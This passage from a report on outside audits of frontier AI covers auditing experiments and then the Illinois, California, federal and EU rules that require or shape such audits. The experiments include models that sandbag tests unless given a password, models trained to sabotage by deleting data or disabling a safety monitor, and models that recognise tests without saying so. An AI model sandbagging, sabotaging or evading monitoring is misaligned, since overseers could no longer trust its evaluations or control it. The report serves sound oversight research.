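One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. Using ordinary chat, the auditing agent found this behaviour in only one of 16 runs. With a tool that separates the model's activations into recognisable features, it found the behaviour in eight, because the tool highlighted features related to regulation and criticism of government. The agent found it more often, in 15 runs, with two of the black-box tools that use a helper model, without access to the model's internals.

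Sometimes the internal evidence misled the agent. One tool altered the activations to make models more honest, but the models then often confessed to faults they did not have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. A more capable agent or an experienced human might have dismissed the false confessions. But implanted behaviours may be easier to detect in activations than flaws that develop gradually during normal training, so the experiment could also overstate the value of these tools.

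*Pando* (2026) suggests one reason for the mixed results. Its experiments varied whether models explained their behaviour truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the models worked at least as well as any white-box method. Some white-box methods worked better than asking when the explanations were missing or false. Auditors are therefore likely to gain most from access to a model's internals when its explanations are unreliable, although they may not know in advance when that is the case.

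### Games with deceptive and openly harmful models

A model can also hide dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests for them, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer may then release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. The researchers came from Britain's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic.

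One team prepared five models for a second team to audit. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging.

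Detectors that examined the models' activations gave better clues than the transcripts did. They correctly flagged deception in one of the sandbagging models, but the odd habits also set off false alarms, and the auditors did not know how far to trust the detectors.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The auditors identified the sandbagging model they had missed earlier, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. Fine-tuning was therefore much better at revealing what a model could do than at proving that it had been sandbagging. Knowing what a model can do may be enough for an auditor who mainly wants to know whether it is dangerous.

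The sandbagging models may have been unusually hard to detect because the first team had trained them to fool auditors. They may also have been unusually easy to correct, since a model that underperforms because of a password might respond to training differently from one that does so for its own reasons. The experiment used too few models, and only one team of auditors, to provide a reliable detection rate.

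Auditors did much better with models that did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated system generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

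The automated system's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The system had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it left that evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. In this case, extra human attention probably helped more than access to the internals would have. The auditor was an Anthropic researcher who does similar work before real releases, so an outsider with the same transcripts might have needed longer.

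### How much access to ask for

In May 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outside evaluators should at minimum get a model's raw chain of thought and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. This was much more access than most had at the time. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its activations, as Anthropic has done, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

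Apollo's main reason for requesting activations is that a model may recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. This is good evidence that reading the chain of thought is not enough. The 6.5% figure is less certain, because researchers have no independent record of what the model recognised, and the lie-detection experiment shows how badly such detectors can perform in new situations. Apollo also does this kind of evaluation professionally and would benefit from the access it recommends, though that does not make its argument wrong.

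Jacob Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They intend the levels to clarify what "appropriate" access means in practice under the EU's code of practice. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
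| 1 | Outputs, chain of thought, earlier training versions, a version without refusals, and the option to turn off filters | Outline of the training data, the system prompt, and details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant increases in ability |
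| 3 | Activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Major increases in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Even the first level gives an auditor far more access than an ordinary account does. METR had roughly this level of access to the GPT-5.6 Sol model itself. Charnock and colleagues recommend the second level, which they think developers could already offer without serious security risks. The results of the sandbagging game support this recommendation, because fine-tuning was the auditors' most useful method.

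The experiments fit the order of the levels less well. In the lie-detection task, nearly all the benefit of looking inside the model came from one hidden layer, but auditors receive no activations below level 3. A developer could add one layer's output to level 2 through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers. That would reveal less than full access to activations and gradients, which Charnock and colleagues warn could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. For a fairness audit, even one layer might be unnecessary, and the auditor should probably ask for more queries.

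Charnock and colleagues say that different forms of access do not appear to substitute for one another. Goyal and colleagues found that this depends on the question. Thirty times as much data almost made up for a missing hidden layer when the probe had to detect familiar lies, but no amount of data helped it detect a switched answer from the output alone. Charnock and colleagues also consider information and time, which Goyal and colleagues did not vary.

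These results do not show that developers can safely refuse deeper access. When more access added little, the researchers usually knew what they were looking for and had confirmed examples to train or check their methods. An auditor of a new model has neither advantage and may discover only during the work that outputs are not enough. An access level fixed in advance could then prevent the auditor from following up a suspicion. A better agreement would start with the access the planned tests require and let the auditor request more for a stated reason.

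Apollo Research also proposes that outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders do not need it. This is easier to defend than a demand for white-box access in every audit, because the developer has already found that access useful. But a developer that never examines its model's internals would not have to give outsiders access to them.

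More access is also of limited use if nobody knows how well the auditors can use it. Developers could check this by including a few models with planted flaws among those they send to outside auditors, as Anthropic did with its own researcher. The auditors could then publish how many planted flaws they found and how often they wrongly flagged a harmless model.

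## Laws that require audits: Illinois and the proposals around it

Most outside examinations of closed models have happened because the developer agreed to them. A developer that disliked the terms could refuse or, as in METR's pilot, leave without the public knowing. Illinois has removed that choice for the largest developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on these companies, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

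### Which companies need an audit, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act requires audits only of large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

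A hospital with a chatbot built on Claude would not need an audit, because it did not train the model. A young company that has spent billions of dollars on training but sold little would not need one either. The Act also leaves out any model trained with less computing power than the threshold, however capable it is. It may leave out more capable models as developers learn to train them with less computing power.

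Illinois SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from about April 1. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same effective date as the statute, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists January 1, 2028.

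The Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so early auditors would have only a short record to examine. Most of the companies should at least have a framework to start from, because California's law has required similar ones since January 2026.

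### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. The statute refers to compliance with "this Section", although Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins describe the audit as covering the whole Act. Section 10 requires the developer to follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use. It also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check compliance with them.

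The safety framework is the developer's own written policy on catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators and manages the models it runs internally.

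The Act lists these topics but sets no minimum level of safety. If a framework requires a certain test before release, the auditor checks that the company ran it. A company can pass even if its framework sets an undemanding threshold for danger. The auditor does not have to test the model, and mainly checks whether the company does what it promised.

Two provisions take the audit somewhat further. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The ban on false statements may also require the auditor to consider whether a published claim is true. If a developer states that its model cannot help a beginner make a pathogen, the auditor could ask for the tests behind the claim and might decide they were too weak to support it. But the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good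 faith, so the auditor could stop after finding that the company had reasonable grounds.

The hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion are a useful example of what an audit could check, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. The Illinois Act requires a framework to address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. If OpenAI's framework had specified who must stop a test after a serious alert, an auditor could have checked whether staff followed that rule when they let the tests continue after an alert. General language about monitoring would have given the auditor little to compare that decision with.

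The Act might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion to the state either. It treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Access, payment and publication

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to work on its premises, and impose confidentiality. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to computer systems. An auditor could argue that it needs transcripts or a working copy of the model, but the Act provides no quick way to resolve a disagreement with the developer.

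The developer also chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers more than ownership. It may or may not cover Accenture's business relationship with Anthropic, or an auditor that also sells the developer consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron.

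Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This disclosure requirement is stricter than what METR's Frontier Risk Report did, since the report did not mark every removal.

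The state may not see much more of the report than the public does. The Illinois General Assembly entitled the state's emergency management agency and attorney general to only a redacted copy. It also exempted any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

A large developer could still dismiss an auditor before the report is finished and hire another, and the Act does not require it to tell anyone.

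Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document and breaking the company's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A critical report could cost more by alarming customers or giving others evidence for a lawsuit. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. That is sensible advice for a client, but auditors may learn less if developers route their safety records through lawyers to keep them confidential.

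### California's two laws, the federal bill and the European rules

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws that prepare for audits but don't require developers to have one. One of them, whose final text is on the bill tracker GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), sets rules for "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how it will select these organisations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have given this work to a new commission and required it to write two standards that are not in the final law, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

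No company has to hire one of these organisations, and Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Companies may still have a reason to use it, because if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The other law, California's AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state from January 1, 2029 before they carry out certain audits. They may not audit their own work or have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, so Accenture's position would be harder to defend in California than in Illinois. Their reports must also describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they received, whereas the Illinois Act requires only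 a description of the method and the kind of information reviewed.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would go further than any of these laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and it was referred to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further progress as of early September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on September 15 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits, and had not endorsed a federal audit mandate before.

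The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, includes two kinds of outside review, one of which is a yearly audit. The audit provision repeats much of the Illinois wording, but it would also give auditors access to staff and systems, and federal rules would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The bill would apply to frontier developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This would include some companies that Illinois leaves out because they spend heavily before they earn much.

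Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years would also need continuous assessment by a federally licensed verification organisation. This organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company follows its own policy. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit or delay the findings. The bill defines adequate safeguards as ones that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors have no agreed way to calculate this, so two honest organisations could easily reach opposite conclusions.

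Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that an organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risks, and the summary names the Illinois law as a target. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the first Illinois audits might never take place. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted the Republican congressman Chip Roy calling federal preemption of state laws a "non-starter" during the debate over an earlier draft.

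The European Union relies more on testing the models themselves. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

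The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, under the conditions for demanding access described earlier. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Measure | Status | Duty to have an outside review | What the reviewers examine | Who chooses them |
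|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Compliance with Section 10, mainly the developer's own framework | Developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, with selection criteria due by 2028 | No | Risks of an AI system | The company that wants an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration from 2029 | No | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The audited company, from registered auditors |
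| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in House committees in September 2026 | Yes, every year, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | Compliance with the framework and, for the largest, whether safeguards are adequate | Developer, from licensed organisations for the continuous assessment |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The model's abilities and risks | Developer |
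| AI Office evaluations | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | When the Commission decides | Compliance with the AI Act, or systemic risks | Commission |

### Researchers who have no agreement

California's registration rule has worried some observers because people describe it so broadly. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the bill, states in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AB 1405 prohibits any unregistered person from conducting an AI audit. If that were right, a student who tested a chatbot for bias could break the law.

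The text bars unregistered people only from carrying out a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. Most black-box research should therefore fall outside the ban, because someone who sends prompts to a chatbot and publishes the answers is studying the model's behaviour, not the company's internal controls.

Some research comes closer to counting as a covered audit. A watchdog group might compare a developer's published framework with its conduct and conclude that the developer broke California's frontier AI law. A university team might examine how an employer checks its hiring software for illegal discrimination. Both would be examining processes that state law requires, and the text doesn't exempt academics, journalists or unpaid work. An earlier version, described in a 2025 California State Assembly analysis,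 defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform, which would have excluded voluntary research.

The final version probably excludes most independent research too. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party". Researchers who choose their own project do not fit that definition, so they might not be able to register. A court would probably hesitate to ban people from work they cannot register for. The enforcement section also deals only with misconduct by registered auditors and sets no specific penalty for unregistered people. The state agency can write further regulations, and could remove the remaining doubt by exempting independent research in them.

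None of the American measures gives outside researchers a safe harbour. The Illinois whistleblower rules protect employees who work on the risk of serious incidents, but not outsiders. Members of the public may report a serious incident to the state, but the Act does not protect them from a lawsuit over how they discovered it. AB 1405 protects employees of auditing firms who report their employer. SB 813 contains no protection for researchers, and the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none.

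The EU code comes closest to protecting outside testers. Signatories promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting user data and following the company's disclosure procedure. This promise resembles the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria. Someone in Reid Southen's position, with an ordinary account and no invitation, would still depend on the company's terms of service.

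### Four levels of assurance

Readers can't tell from the word "audit" alone how much confidence to place in the result. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make this clearer. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the developer.

| Level | Trust in the developer | Evidence | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor accepts much of what the developer provides | A time-limited review of particular systems, with some non-public information | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
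| 2 | The auditor relies less on the developer's statements | Much wider access to non-public information, and a review of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | The auditor does not assume honesty | Continuing scrutiny, with evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception | No, it needs further research |
| 4 | The auditor expects a determined attempt to deceive | Permanent verification that could support a treaty between rival states | No, it needs much more research |

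The investigation at OpenAI illustrates the difference between the lower levels. A team that accepted OpenAI's first 80 transcripts and described what was in them would have been working at level 1. Level 2 requires checks like tracing random messages back to their authors, which revealed that most of the activity was missing. To reach level 3, the investigators would have needed some assurance that OpenAI could not have altered or withheld records undetected, for example from logs that an outside party had kept from the start. At level 4, a government might have to convince a hostile one that it has no secret data centre training a forbidden model.

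Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers in general and level 2 as the next goal for the leading ones. They published the levels before Illinois passed its law, so they did not rate the law.

The Illinois audit fits best at level 1, with some features of level 2. Like a level 2 audit, it covers the company's management as well as its models, and the auditor has a legal right to non-public material. But the developer supplies that material and can control how the auditor handles it. The Act does not require the auditor to verify that the records are complete, speak to staff or make unannounced inspections. A demanding auditor with a cooperative developer could reach level 2, but an auditor could also meet the Act's minimum by just reading the documents it received. The audit cannot reach level 3 or 4 because the Act gives the auditor no means of uncovering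 careful deception.

What an audit examines matters as well as its level. A level 2 audit in Illinois would give readers good reason to believe that a developer had followed its framework, but they would not know whether the framework was strict enough. They could learn more about how dangerous a model is from a less thorough evaluation of it, like those in the EU code. The continuous assessment in the FRONTIER Act would combine wide access with a judgement on the safeguards, which makes it the closest of these measures to a level 2 audit of safety. The organisations doing the assessment would also have to disclose any material limits on their access.

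### Whether there are enough auditors

Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to leave developers with few qualified auditors at first. Financial auditors know how to check a company's controls but may not understand frontier models. AI safety researchers understand the models but may not know how to check controls, and some depend too much on the developers to qualify as independent. METR's free computing credits, for instance, might count against its independence.

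The shortage may be manageable, because the law covers only a small number of companies and gives them until 2028 to prepare. The FRONTIER Act would also let a verification organisation subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. An accounting firm could then examine management controls and hire a group like Apollo Research to study the model. But if audits start too quickly and every developer needs an auditor in the same month, auditors will have little reason to turn down a client that offers poor access.

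Businesses have also objected that auditors have no settled standards to apply. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and warned that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. A supporter, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses already rely on. That is a useful aim, but AI auditors have no rules on acceptable risk comparable to the detailed accounting rules on revenue.

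Bennett's objection still has merit against the final law. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few may be available in 2029. Registration identifies auditors and gives the public somewhere to complain, but it does not prove competence, and the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse the auditors it lists. SB 813 addresses part of the problem by bringing together safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to identify standards.

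### Box-ticking and the cost of compliance

When an audit checks a company against its own promises, the company can benefit from promising less. A developer that commits to 20 difficult tests and completes 19 has a deviation to explain in public, while one that commits to five easy tests can get a clean report. The Illinois Act discourages this a little by requiring a developer that materially weakens its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody has the power to reject those reasons.

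Federal minimum requirements, as in the FRONTIER Act, would limit how weak a framework could be. Having auditors assess whether the safeguards are adequate would address the problem more directly, but it would make their job much harder and more subjective. Companies can at least predict what a compliance audit will require.

The thresholds in these measures address much of the concern that audits help large companies by making it expensive to compete with them. A company that earns $500 million a year, or has spent $1 billion on developing AI, can afford an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers but could leave out dangerous models that are cheap to train.

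Auditors may face a higher barrier than developers. California's registered auditors must pay annual fees, document their procedures and keep their records for ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's rules on independence and reports by following their profession's standards, so established accounting firms have an easier route than small research groups. SB 813 is more open, since it lists universities and nonprofits among the bodies that may become verification organisations.

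### Who pays the auditors, and who checks them

An auditor paid by a developer has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which prevents the most direct pressure, but the developer can still hire someone else the following year. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit have the same weakness, because both let the developer pay its auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

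An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a different arrangement can work. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a system that assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others check some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

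The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the common fund contributed by itself. A pollution reading is also easier for a second inspector to repeat than a judgement about the risk from an AI model. Still, Illinois could adopt a similar system without much new administration, since it already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act. It could add the auditors' fees to that charge and choose the auditors itself. Random assignment would have to wait until there were enough auditors.

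Licensing is another way to keep auditors honest. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, the Transparency Coalition reports, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to make. This would give auditors a strong reason to document the problems they find. It might also lead them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

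Someone also has to supervise the licensing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and restricted the consulting those auditors can sell to their clients. The Illinois Act has no equivalent and sets no penalty for auditors who do careless work. The FRONTIER Act would put a Commerce Department official in charge of licences and require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether verification organisations are independent of the AI industry.

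Some people would prefer the government to examine the models itself. Government testers do not depend on developers' fees and can use classified knowledge. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. But government reviewers have published little, and a change of administration can alter what they look for. They also face the same shortage of experts as private auditors. Private audits with published reports would give the public a second source of evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would still decide whether to suspend a model.
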